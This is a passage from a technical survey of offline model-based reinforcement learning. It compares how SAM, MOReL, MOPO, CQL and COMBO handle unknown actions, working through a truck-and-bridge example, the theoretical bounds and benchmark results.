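MOReL, however, only penalizes unknown actions, whereas SAM forbids them. Suppose the log contained only the first trajectory, in which an empty truck crosses the bridge. SAM's planner would report that no plan exists. MOReL's planner always returns a policy, and here it would return Bridge followed by an arbitrary unknown action, with a value of $-81$. It would choose Bridge first only because that delays HALT by one step. A user would have to recognize the negative value as a warning. Where outcomes are random, the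 planner may also choose a policy with a small probability of reaching HALT if the rewards from its other outcomes are high enough.

MOReL also tolerates error inside the known region. SAM's model exactly predicts the result of every step it allows, so a 500-step plan is as reliable as a one-step plan. In MOReL, if each known step may be off by $\alpha = 0.001$, the probability that a 500-step run leaves its predicted course can reach 39%. In exchange, MOReL can model actions with random outcomes, since it predicts a distribution over next states.

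The most important difference is in how the two methods generalize. SAM assumes that an action's preconditions are a list of required values, so two examples can be enough to prove the action safe in a thousand other states. MOReL's definition requires a guarantee but provides no logical structure for deriving one. For finite environments, the proof obtains the guarantee by counting how often each exact state-action pair occurs in the log, which is useless for a robot whose joint angles never repeat. The practical version relies on neural networks to generalize, and their predictions for new states come with no proof.

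### Disagreement among networks

Nobody can compute the distance between the model and the real environment without knowing the real environment. In practice, MOReL measures how much several learned models disagree. Kidambi and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same log, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. Each network $f_i$ predicts the average next state, and the disagreement on a pair is the largest distance between any two predictions:

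$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert_2.$$

A pair is unknown if its disagreement exceeds a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold at the mean disagreement over all logged pairs plus $\beta$ standard deviations. With $\beta = 0$, logged pairs with above-average disagreement are unknown. At the largest $\beta$ they considered, the threshold equals the highest disagreement in the log, so every logged pair is known. A simulated rollout that reaches an unknown pair ends there with a penalty, which they set 30 to 200 points below the worst reward in the dataset.

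In the theory, the detector uses total variation to compare the model with reality, but this detector uses disagreement to compare learned networks with one another. Networks that differ widely can't all be right, so high disagreement is good evidence of error. Low disagreement shows only that the networks learned the same thing, which may be wrong.

SAM applies a stricter version of the same test, since it requires agreement among all the models that fit the log, including the real one. An ensemble has only four models, which fit the log approximately and may not include the real one. For the bridge, two of the eight descriptions that fit the log predict that a loaded truck arrives at C still loaded. The four networks share their design and their data, and in this log every drive changes the truck's location and leaves its cargo unchanged. All four may well learn that rule, predict the result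 of Bridge from location alone, and so agree that the truck arrives loaded. Four random draws from the eight descriptions would all agree on this only once in 256 times.

The networks then agree perfectly about the loaded crossing, so no disagreement threshold flags the pair, and the pessimistic process treats it as known. The planner picks the worthless bridge plan, just as it would without any safeguard. The theorem remains true, but its premise fails because the detector has marked as known a pair on which the model is completely wrong. Adding more networks with the same bias would not help.

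How often this happens in practice is uncertain. He notes that uncertainty estimates can be inaccurate and hard to obtain. But *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where ensemble disagreement works as intended. The task is a choice between two slot-machine arms, and the log contains only pulls of the first. The ensemble's disagreement was roughly ten times larger for the second arm than for the first. However, this log contains no pattern that could mislead all the networks in the same way.

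Setting the threshold creates another gap between theory and practice. Kidambi and colleagues chose MOReL's settings by running policies in the real environment. They did not train on these runs, but someone with only logged data could not have done them.

### The 2020 experiments

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots that learn to move: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, they partly trained a policy and then recorded five datasets, each with the equivalent of a million time steps. One dataset came from this policy alone. In each of the other four, 40% of the data came from the policy, 40% from a noisier version of it and 20% from random actions. They compared MOReL with published results for BCQ, BEAR and several variants of BRAC. These three model-free methods keep the learned policy close to the one that generated the data.

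MOReL had the best average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, and the next best method led on 5. MOReL won all ten comparisons on Ant and Hopper and lost all five on HalfCheetah. The comparison is not quite fair to either side, because the earlier methods' settings were tuned separately for each random seed, while MOReL's threshold was tuned for each dataset.

The table shows average returns over five seeds for the dataset recorded by the partly trained policy alone. The last column gives MOReL's result on a dataset of the same size recorded by an untrained policy acting at random.

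| Robot | Partly trained policy itself | Best earlier method | MOReL | MOReL, random log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,202 | 2,774 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 6,209 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 2,907 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
| Ant | 1,241 | 2,839 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

With the better log, MOReL learned a policy considerably better than the one that produced the log, so closing off the unknown region did not limit it to imitation. On Hopper, even the random log led to a policy about twice as good as the partly trained one. The theory predicts a drop like the one from the fourth column to the fifth when the best policy spends more of its time in the unknown region.

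On twelve datasets from the D4RL benchmark, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOReL averaged 64.4. CQL, a model-free method that lowers value estimates, averaged 54.9, and MOPO, another model-based method from 2020, averaged 36.6. MOReL's lead came from Hopper and Walker2d. On the four HalfCheetah datasets, it averaged about 40, compared with 47 for CQL and 48 for MOPO.

To find out what the pessimistic process contributes, Kidambi and colleagues ran the same kind of policy optimization on a learned model without it. This version did about as well as BCQ and BEAR. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its performance in the real environment could collapse after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, which they take as a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. MOReL's performance rose almost steadily. Without the pessimistic process, knowing when to stop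 optimizing would have required trials in the real environment.

They also tracked each policy's value in the pessimistic process during training. It stayed close to the real value and never substantially exceeded it, as the upper inequality predicts. The check covers only four robots, with settings chosen using access to the real environment, and it can't show how the detector behaves on a log that leads every network to wrong predictions.

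### Where to cut a rollout, and what the cut is worth

Later methods have kept the threshold but apply it differently. MOReL tests each step separately, so a long rollout can pass through hundreds of steps whose uncertainty is just below the threshold. *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds up the uncertainty along the rollout and cuts it when the total grows too large. It keeps a penalty at the cut and proves a bound similar to MOReL's.

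Other methods drop the penalty. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024), the rollout stops, and the learner makes no value update for the truncated step. Ni and colleagues also stop at a threshold but let the learner use its own value estimate for the state where the rollout ends, without deliberate pessimism. They train the policy to do well on average over the ensemble's models and to adapt after deployment to what it observes. Long rollouts limit overestimation because the final value estimate has a weight of only $\gamma^H$ after $H$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, this weight is about 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.006 after 512. On 33 datasets, their method performed about as well as leading conservative algorithms, and it set the best published result on seven.

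Ni and colleagues argue against the penalty using the task with two slot-machine arms. A sufficiently penalized agent pulls the logged arm forever, even if the other pays much better, while their agent tries the unseen arm and keeps it if it is better. Trying it does little harm because the agent can switch back, but at the bridge a failed attempt ends the episode. An agent that maximizes its average return would still take the roads unless it gave the loaded crossing a probability of success above 0.9, since $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. If there were no roads, it would try the crossing at any probability above zero.

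*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also uses such a threshold, but while training the world model rather than the policy. It leaves predictions beyond the cutoff out of the training objective.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) replaces ensemble disagreement with a learned energy as the test for ending a rollout. A network assigns this energy, a single number, to each combination of state, action and next state. Training makes the energy low for logged transitions and high for invented ones. The method assumes that real next states lie near a surface with few dimensions, the data manifold. To invent examples close to this surface, it compresses each next state into five or ten numbers, adds noise, and searches from there for plausible alternatives, so the network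 has to learn fine distinctions near the data. During a rollout, the method searches for the next state with the lowest energy and ends the rollout if that energy is above a threshold.

Fang and colleagues show that this amounts to planning in MOReL's process with a reward of 0 in the dead end instead of $-\kappa$. Zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative. If a truck lost a point for every step on the road, a dead end worth 0 would be attractive. One of their lemmas states that ending a rollout never raises a policy's value, but this is false for negative rewards, which their assumptions permit.

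Their detector has some support, since energy correlated with prediction error at 0.79 on a HalfCheetah test set that included artificially disturbed samples. But this doesn't show that it solves the bridge problem. A loaded truck at C is a normal next state because the road trajectory ends there, so only the link between that state and the crossing is suspicious. An energy network whose output for crossings doesn't depend on the cargo would miss that link, as the ensemble does.

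On D4RL the method averaged 80.8, against 80.0 for the best competitor. The margin is small, and the paper is a preprint whose conclusion still has a blank where the percentage improvement should be. MOPO averages 70.3 in this comparison but 36.6 in the 2020 one, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

The method also subtracts a graded penalty based on disagreement about future value, and Fang and colleagues measured each safeguard's contribution by removing it:

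| Dataset | Both safeguards | No cut | No graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d, medium | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the cut lowered performance by 3 to 14 points, while removing the graded penalty lowered it by 22 to 38. Fang and colleagues conclude that a threshold alone lets through some unreliable transitions, and that the policy then exploits the errors in them.

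## MOPO: rewards reduced where the model is uncertain

A graded penalty can also do the whole job, without any cut. MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, published at about the same time as MOReL, subtracts from every reward an amount that grows with the learned model's estimated error:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for a state-action pair, and $\lambda$ converts that estimate into units of reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy inside the learned model on the reduced rewards. Unlike MOReL, MOPO has no dead-end HALT state, so a policy can cross an uncertain region if the rewards beyond it outweigh the penalty. Yu and colleagues wanted policies that could depart from the logged behaviour, because that behaviour may be mediocre or come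 from a different task.

### From an error in value to a penalty

Let $M$ be the real decision process, $\hat M$ the same process with the learned transition rule $\hat T$ in place of the real rule $T$, and $V^\pi$ the real value function of policy $\pi$. The model's error on one pair, measured in value, is

$$G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

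Yu and colleagues adapt an earlier lemma to show that these errors add up to the exact difference between the policy's value in the model and its real value:

$$J(\pi,\hat M) - J(\pi,M) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, G(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

To prove the formula, suppose the policy runs in the model for $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. The expected return equals the real value when $j = 0$ and approaches the model's value as $j$ grows. Going from $j$ to $j+1$ replaces one real transition with a predicted one, which changes the expected return by the expected value of $\gamma^{j+1} G$ at that step. Adding up these changes over all $j$ gives the formula.

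Nobody can compute $G$ offline, since it depends on the real values and the real transitions. But it has an upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, all values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}\big(\hat T(s,a), T(s,a)\big).$$

Yu and colleagues use the same constant when rewards may be negative, but it then has to be twice as large. Total variation distance treats small errors harshly. If a robot's environment and the model are both deterministic and the predicted joint angle is slightly wrong, the distance is already 1, its maximum. Yu and colleagues also offer a version that uses the physical distance between the predicted and real next states. This version assumes that values change smoothly from state to state, which they say is generally impossible to verify.

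They call $u$ an admissible error estimator if it is at least as large as the model's true error on every state-action pair. With such a $u$ and $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalty at each step covers the most that the model's error there could be worth. Writing $\tilde M$ for the learned process with reduced rewards, we get

$$J(\pi,M) \ge J(\pi,\tilde M) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

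As with MOReL's cap on overestimation, this holds however many policies the optimizer searches.

### What the guarantee promises

A low estimate alone is worth little, since a method could satisfy the inequality by predicting disaster for everything. MOPO's main theorem also limits how much the caution costs. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ that policy $\pi$ is expected to meet in the learned model. If $u$ is admissible and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the penalized process, then

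$$J(\hat\pi,M) \ge \max_\pi \big\{ J(\pi,M) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \big\}.$$

The factor of 2 arises because the learned model may undervalue a policy $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$, and the penalty subtracts another $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. Since $\hat\pi$ has the highest return in the penalized process, and its true return is at least that high, it can fall short of $\pi$ by at most $2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

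For the behaviour policy, which produced the log, $\epsilon_u$ should be small, because the model learned from the states and actions that this policy visits. Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO should do at least about as well as the behaviour policy. This conclusion relies on $u$ being small on the logged data, which is expected but not part of the theorem.

The penalty for leaving the logged data depends on the estimated model error along the policy's path, not on its distance from the data. If the model generalizes correctly and $u$ reflects this, a policy can go far from the data with almost no penalty. A policy that passes through poorly modelled regions raises the guaranteed return only if its real return exceeds the other policies' by more than twice the penalty. The guarantee takes the maximum over policies at every level of risk, so nobody has to decide in advance how far the learned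 policy may stray from the data.

MOPO's bound is as sensitive to the horizon as MOReL's. If the error is $\alpha$ on every state-action pair and rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, then with the doubled constant the loss $2\lambda\epsilon_u$ equals $4\gamma R\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same as the corresponding term in MOReL's bound. MOPO's bound is tighter when errors are uneven, since it includes only the error along the policy's path.

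### A price for crossing the bridge

In the truck example, MOPO reduces the reward for driving a loaded truck over the bridge from 10 to $10 - \lambda u$, so the shortcut is worth $0.9(10 - \lambda u)$. The road plan has no error on any step and keeps its value of 8.1, so the planner chooses it only if $\lambda u$ exceeds 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the shortcut is worth 8.55 and the planner sends the truck to the bridge, where it earns nothing.

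With a penalty of 5 the planner takes the roads, but the shortcut's score of 4.5 is still too high, because its real value is 0. The score becomes a lower bound only when the penalty reaches 10, the full amount of the falsely predicted reward. A penalty too small to give a lower bound can therefore still lead to the right choice if the safe alternative is nearly as good as the shortcut is predicted to be. MOPO can handle errors in the reward by treating it as part of the next state.

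The right $\lambda$ also depends on how much the goal is worth. If the goal were worth 100, the roads would score 81 and the shortcut, with the same penalty of 5, would score 85.5, so the planner would switch to the bridge. In theory $\lambda$ grows with the largest reward, which prevents this, but an engineer who sets $\lambda$ by hand has to raise it too. In SAM, the precondition "truck empty" keeps loaded trucks off the bridge whatever the goal is worth.

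Penalizing uncertain actions works better than forbidding them when the model is slightly wrong and a failure only loses reward. Suppose a policy can stay where it earns 1 per step, or take one unfamiliar action that also earns 1 and, according to the model, leads to a region where it earns 2 per step. The discount factor is 0.99, the model is exact everywhere else, and its error on the unfamiliar action is at most 0.1. Staying is worth 100. The penalty for the action is $0.99 \times 200 \times 0.1 = 19.8$, so its penalized value is $1 - 19.8 + 0.99 \times 200 = 179.2$. The policy's true value is also 179.2 in the worst case, where the action leads to a place with no reward one time in ten. MOReL with a threshold of $\alpha = 0.01$ would mark the action as unknown, so its policy would stay and get only 100.

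Under this calculation, a 10% chance of losing everything is acceptable if the average is high enough. A user may want to rule out that risk for the nano-robots in Stern and Juba's motivating case, which get no second attempt. In that case, a precondition works better.

### The penalty and the rollouts in practice

Yu and colleagues trained seven neural networks on the log and kept the five that best predicted 1,000 held-out transitions. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. MOPO's practical $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, expressed as a single number for all the state's dimensions. They acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" and leave $\lambda$ for the user to choose.

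A network's predicted standard deviation mostly reflects how much outcomes varied in the data, so it can be larger or smaller than the model's error. If a road is icy and the log contains a thousand crossings with widely varying results, the model may fit the distribution perfectly, but $u$ is still large and the policy needlessly avoids the road. In the truck's log, every outcome is certain, so a network that predicts the result of Bridge from location alone may give the loaded crossing a standard deviation close to zero. At $u = 0.001$, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1,000 to keep the truck off the bridge.

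To train the policy, MOPO starts from a logged state, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps, and stores the transitions with their reduced rewards. A randomly chosen network predicts each step. The policy learns from batches of 5% real transitions and 95% rollout transitions. On the D4RL benchmark the rollouts lasted one or five steps, which gives errors little time to accumulate. Short rollouts don't help with the bridge, because "truck at A, loaded" is a logged state and the false crossing takes a single step. MOPO with short rollouts collapses even when it runs on the true dynamics, so model error is not the only danger.

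No one can check from the log that $u$ is admissible, because, as Ni and colleagues note, the data define a model only on the state-action pairs they contain. If a model lets loaded trucks cross the bridge, $u = 0$ is admissible when the real bridge carries them, but only $u = 1$ is admissible when it doesn't. The truck's log is consistent with both cases. Without further assumptions, a cautious learner would have to set $u$ to its maximum on every missing pair, and would gain almost nothing from being allowed to take actions outside the data, as MOPO permits. SAM avoids this only by assuming that preconditions are lists of required values.

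In practice, users have to tune $\lambda$. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D, with several values of $\lambda$. Without a penalty, the policy earned the most reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Larger values narrowed the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in the simulator, but lowered the reward in the model. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids fixing a single $\lambda$ by treating return and uncertainty as separate objectives and producing a range of policies that balance them differently. It still measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation in the ensemble.

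### The 2020 experiments

On twelve D4RL datasets for simulated robots, MOPO averaged 36.7, while MBPO, the model-based method it extends with a penalty, averaged 23.5. MOPO had the highest score of the six methods compared on half of the datasets. It did best on the "mixed" datasets, which contain everything a policy did while it was learning. It did poorly on some datasets collected by a single partly trained policy. On the Walker2d dataset of this kind, it scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a model-free BRAC variant, scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suggest that the actions in such datasets vary too little for the model to generalize well.

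They also built two tasks that require behaviour outside the dataset. For the first, they took a log of a HalfCheetah robot learning to run and recomputed its rewards to favour height as well as speed, so that the best policy would jump while running. For the second, they took a log of an Ant robot learning to run straight ahead and recomputed its rewards to favour running at an angle of 30 degrees. The table gives average returns, with the best single run in each log for comparison.

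| Task | Best logged run | Best model-free method | MOPO | MOPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jumping | 1,809 | 1,070 | 4,017 | −981 |
| Ant, 30 degrees | 2,312 | 2,333 | 2,531 | 19 |

In the jumping task, MOPO's return was more than double that of the best logged run, but its lead on the Ant task was much smaller. Without the penalty, returns in the jumping task varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,625 over six seeds. MBPO, which also lacks a penalty, had a return of 2,971 there. On the mixed HalfCheetah dataset, where the task hadn't changed, removing the penalty made no difference to the average return. With a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, which requires the simulator to compute, the return in the jumping task was 3,819, slightly less than with the practical $u$.

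MOPO's generalization on the Ant task failed at larger angles. At 45 degrees, it earned 2,571, about four fifths of the best logged run's return. At 60 degrees it earned 841, no better than the average logged run, and at 90 degrees its return was negative. The penalty didn't stop MOPO from learning a poor policy when the log contained little useful data for the task.

For most D4RL datasets, Yu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and the rollout length by trying 1 and 5 for each and reporting the best final performance. As with MOReL, this required trials in the real environment.

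### How well the penalties track real errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six uncertainty measures with the model's true error. To collect the kind of errors an optimizer finds, they first trained policies in the model without a penalty. They kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most and replayed each predicted step in the simulator to see the true outcome.

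MOPO's uncertainty measure had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.58 on HalfCheetah and 0.73 on Hopper. MOReL's measure, the largest disagreement between two networks, did about as well. The standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines each network's predicted spread with the disagreement between their means, did slightly better, at 0.61 and 0.79. Two measures from other methods were nearly uncorrelated with the error on HalfCheetah. When Lu and colleagues instead tested the HalfCheetah models on other logged datasets, the correlation for MOPO's measure was 0.78. The measure was therefore less reliable on policies that exploited the model, which is where its accuracy matters most for MOPO.

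The measures detected large prediction errors better than they detected distance from the data. This suits MOPO, which should let a policy visit unfamiliar states that the model predicts well. Lu and colleagues also found that errors spike during a rollout, and that the simulated robot can return to realistic states afterward. A longer rollout is therefore usable if the penalty is large at the spikes.

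Lu and colleagues set the rollout length to 20 steps for all datasets, measured uncertainty by the ensemble's standard deviation, and adjusted the penalty weight $\lambda$ automatically. The average score rose to 49.0, against 34.2 for MOPO in their rerun. When they tuned the uncertainty measure, $\lambda$, the rollout length and the number of networks separately for each dataset, it rose to 65.2, about the same as MOReL's published average. Some of the best settings were far outside the range that Yu and colleagues had searched, with $\lambda$ as high as 39 and rollouts of up to 47 steps. The tuned version shows what a reward penalty can achieve, but an offline user would have to find these settings without testing policies. Lu and colleagues hope that better methods of offline evaluation will make this possible.

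### The 2025 re-evaluation

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) criticize undocumented tuning across the field. Researchers who run more trials in the real environment report higher scores, so the comparisons partly measure tuning effort. Jackson and colleagues propose that a method include a fixed range for each setting that applies to all tasks, and that researchers report performance for a stated number of test episodes.

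Their protocol trains 20 policies with settings drawn randomly from the method's range. It then picks eight and simulates a user who tests one policy at a time and sees one noisy return per episode. After each episode, it records the true average return of the policy that looks best so far. It repeats the simulation 500 times. More testing did not always help. In one model-free method, some policies had a lower average return but a higher best episode than their rivals, and they often looked best in early tests. Selecting among noisy estimates is therefore a problem in tuning too.

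Jackson and colleagues rewrote ten methods with as few differences in code as possible and tested them on nine datasets. Six of the datasets covered tasks other than locomotion, including handling a pen, kitchen tasks and mazes. On those six, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO (a model-based method that lowers value estimates) never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions. The papers that introduced these methods had tested them mainly on simulated locomotion. Researchers also customarily gave model-based methods the environment's own rule for when an episode ends, which a real user may not have.

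On locomotion, the new implementations reversed the 2020 ranking of MOPO and MOReL. Averaged over the twelve datasets of the earlier comparisons, the new MOPO scores 54.2 and the new MOReL 37.0, whereas the published scores were 36.7 and 64.4. Behaviour cloning averages 39.8. Differences in code and tuning evidently affect scores as much as the choice between a penalty and a threshold, so these results don't show which is the better safeguard.

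The scores on expert data test MOPO's theory more directly. On Hopper data from an expert policy, behaviour cloning scored 109.5 and MOPO scored 2.2. On Walker2d the scores were 108.5 and 55.5. According to the theorem, MOPO should perform at least roughly as well as the behaviour policy, so in these runs $u$ was not a good bound on the error, or the training didn't find the best policy in the penalized process. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, a model-free algorithm that penalizes departures from the logged actions. The combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

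*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a procedure for tuning MOPO's dynamics model and uncertainty estimate entirely offline. According to the paper, the accompanying value estimates are unlikely to be accurate for methods like MOPO, so a user would still deploy the policy without a reliable forecast of its return.

### Checking the model against a second value estimate

*VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) estimates the value of the behaviour policy in two ways while training the model, once directly from the logged rewards and once from the model's predictions. If the model is accurate, the two estimates should agree, so *VIPO* adds their squared difference to the model's training loss. An existing method, such as MOPO, then uses the trained model to optimize the policy as before, including its reward penalty.

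With VIPO's model, MOPO's average score on D4RL rose from 70.3 to 74.4, and prediction error on held-out logged data fell by about 30%. The 70.3 is higher than the 2020 score because it comes from retraining on a newer version of the datasets.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether MOPO's $u$ rises when relevant data is removed, as a useful measure of ignorance should. From a Walker2d log of about 300,000 transitions, they selected 1,000 at random and gathered all their close neighbours, almost 50,000 in total. They deleted between 0% and 100% of this group in steps of ten percentage points, retrained the models each time, and measured $u$ at the selected points. As more data was deleted, $u$ rose steadily with VIPO's training but stayed nearly flat with MOPO's ordinary training.

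VIPO's consistency check still can't detect that the model wrongly allows a loaded truck to cross the bridge. The check compares two estimates of the behaviour policy's value, one from the log and one from the model. The logged operator never drove a loaded truck onto the bridge, so the two estimates agree despite the error, the added loss is zero, and the error stays in the model.

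## CQL and COMBO: low value estimates for actions outside the data

MOReL and MOPO try to measure where a dynamics model is wrong, but neither detects an error about the bridge if the model's estimated uncertainty there is low. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduces conservative Q-learning (CQL), which uses no dynamics model and doesn't estimate uncertainty. CQL learns Q-values directly from the log and lowers the values of actions that the log doesn't contain. COMBO, published a year later, combines this approach with a learned dynamics model.

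### How Q-learning overestimates unseen actions

The maximum in the Q-learning update can pick an action that isn't in the log, as it did with Bridge when its extrapolated value was 10. Kumar and colleagues point out that training constantly uses the values of unlogged actions but never the value of an unlogged state, because the log also contains the state that follows each logged action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that even a plain table of Q-values has this problem, since the data never update a missing action's value and its random starting value may be the highest.

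Bootstrapping makes the error larger. Suppose the maximum overestimates the next state's value by only 0.1 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each update carries over the previous error, discounted, and adds a new one, so the total approaches $0.1 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 9.9$. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still attributes accumulating error and considerable overestimation to unseen actions.

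BEAR constrains the policy so that it rarely chooses unseen actions, but it doesn't correct the Q-values of those actions. Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR on Hopper data from an expert policy and compared the Q-value of the logged action with the highest Q-value among several random actions. The random action's value was higher, and the gap grew during training. The policy's real performance eventually deteriorated. With CQL, the logged action generally had the higher value, and performance did not collapse.

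### The objective and the update

In each round, CQL chooses the new Q-function that minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\mu(a|s)}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi \hat Q^k(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the operator took action $a$. The squared part is ordinary Q-learning. It keeps each logged action's value close to its target $\hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi \hat Q^k$, which is the logged reward plus the discounted old value of the policy's next action. The expectation under $\mu$ lowers the values of actions drawn from $\mu$, a distribution that favours the policy's choices. The expectation under $\hat\pi_\beta$ has a minus sign, so it raises the values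 of logged actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the two expectations count relative to the squared part.

If the Q-values are entries in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the update

$$\hat Q^{k+1}(s,a) = \hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi \hat Q^k(s,a) - \alpha\left[\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right].$$

An action's estimated value falls if $\mu$ picks it more often than the behaviour policy did and rises if $\mu$ picks it less often. If $\mu$ equals the behaviour policy, the estimates don't change.

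In practice, Kumar and colleagues choose $\mu$ to favor the actions with the highest current Q-values, with a bonus for spreading probability across actions. The expectation under $\mu$ then becomes $\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth version of the maximum. The change adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

### Which values the bound covers

A simpler version of CQL omits the term that raises the estimated values of logged actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, this version's estimate for every action in every logged state is at or below the true Q-value. The full version gives a tighter bound, but only on the policy's average value. When $\mu$ is the policy $\pi$ under evaluation, $\hat V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat Q^\pi(s,a)]$ is a lower bound on the true value $V^\pi(s)$ in each logged state, though the Q-values of individual actions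 may be too high.

The two versions give different estimates at the truck's starting state, where the truck is empty at A. The log contains Load once and Bridge once in this state, so each has a share of one half. The true value of Load is 8.1, and the true value of Bridge is 0, because an empty truck at C can't reach the goal. Suppose the policy always chooses Load, the values of later states are correct, and $\alpha = 1$. The full version lowers Load by $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$, to 7.1, and raises Bridge by 1, to 1. The policy's estimated value is then 7.1, a valid lower bound, but the estimate for Bridge is above its true value. The simpler version would lower Load to 6.1 and leave Bridge at 0.

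How large $\alpha$ must be depends on sampling error, the difference between what the log happened to record and the true averages. If there is none, any positive $\alpha$ is enough. Otherwise, Kumar and colleagues' condition amounts to

$$\alpha > \frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_{s\in\mathcal{D}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{|\mathcal{D}(s)|}\;D_{\text{CQL}}(s)}, \qquad D_{\text{CQL}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)} - 1\right).$$

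$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|\mathcal{D}(s)|$ is the number of visits to $s$, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how much rewards and transitions vary and on the required confidence. Quadrupling the visits halves the necessary weight. $D_{\text{CQL}}$ measures how far the policy departs from the logged behaviour. When the two agree, it is zero and no weight satisfies the condition, because there is no penalty to cancel the sampling error.

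These results hold for a fixed policy. When the policy changes during training, the bound also requires it to change slowly compared with the Q-values, so Kumar and colleagues set the policy's learning rate to 0.00003 and the Q-function's three to ten times higher. They also prove that the final policy does at least about as well as the behaviour policy, up to an error that shrinks with more data and grows with the square of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. The proofs cover Q-functions represented by tables, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general.

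### A loaded truck at A

In the state "loaded, at A", the log contains only Road A–B, worth 9, and Bridge again has its extrapolated value of 10. This state violates the assumption in Kumar and colleagues' proofs that every action occurs in every logged state. Bridge's share of the logged actions here is zero, so the update would divide by zero. The objective can still lower Bridge's value, because it doesn't need a target for Bridge to do so.

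With only these two actions, the smooth version of the penalty is $\alpha \log(1 + e^{Q_{\text{Bridge}} - Q_{\text{Road}}})$, which depends only on the gap between their values. When Bridge is at 10 and the road is at 9, the slope is about $0.73\alpha$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers Bridge by $0.73\alpha\eta$ and raises the road by the same amount. Reversing the ranking means closing a gap of 1, which takes one step with $\alpha\eta$ above 0.68 or several smaller ones. The squared part of the objective then returns the road to 9. It doesn't correct Bridge, which isn't in the data, so Bridge's value keeps falling, though ever more slowly. In a table that value would have no lower limit, while in a network it depends on when training stops and on the other values that share the same weights.

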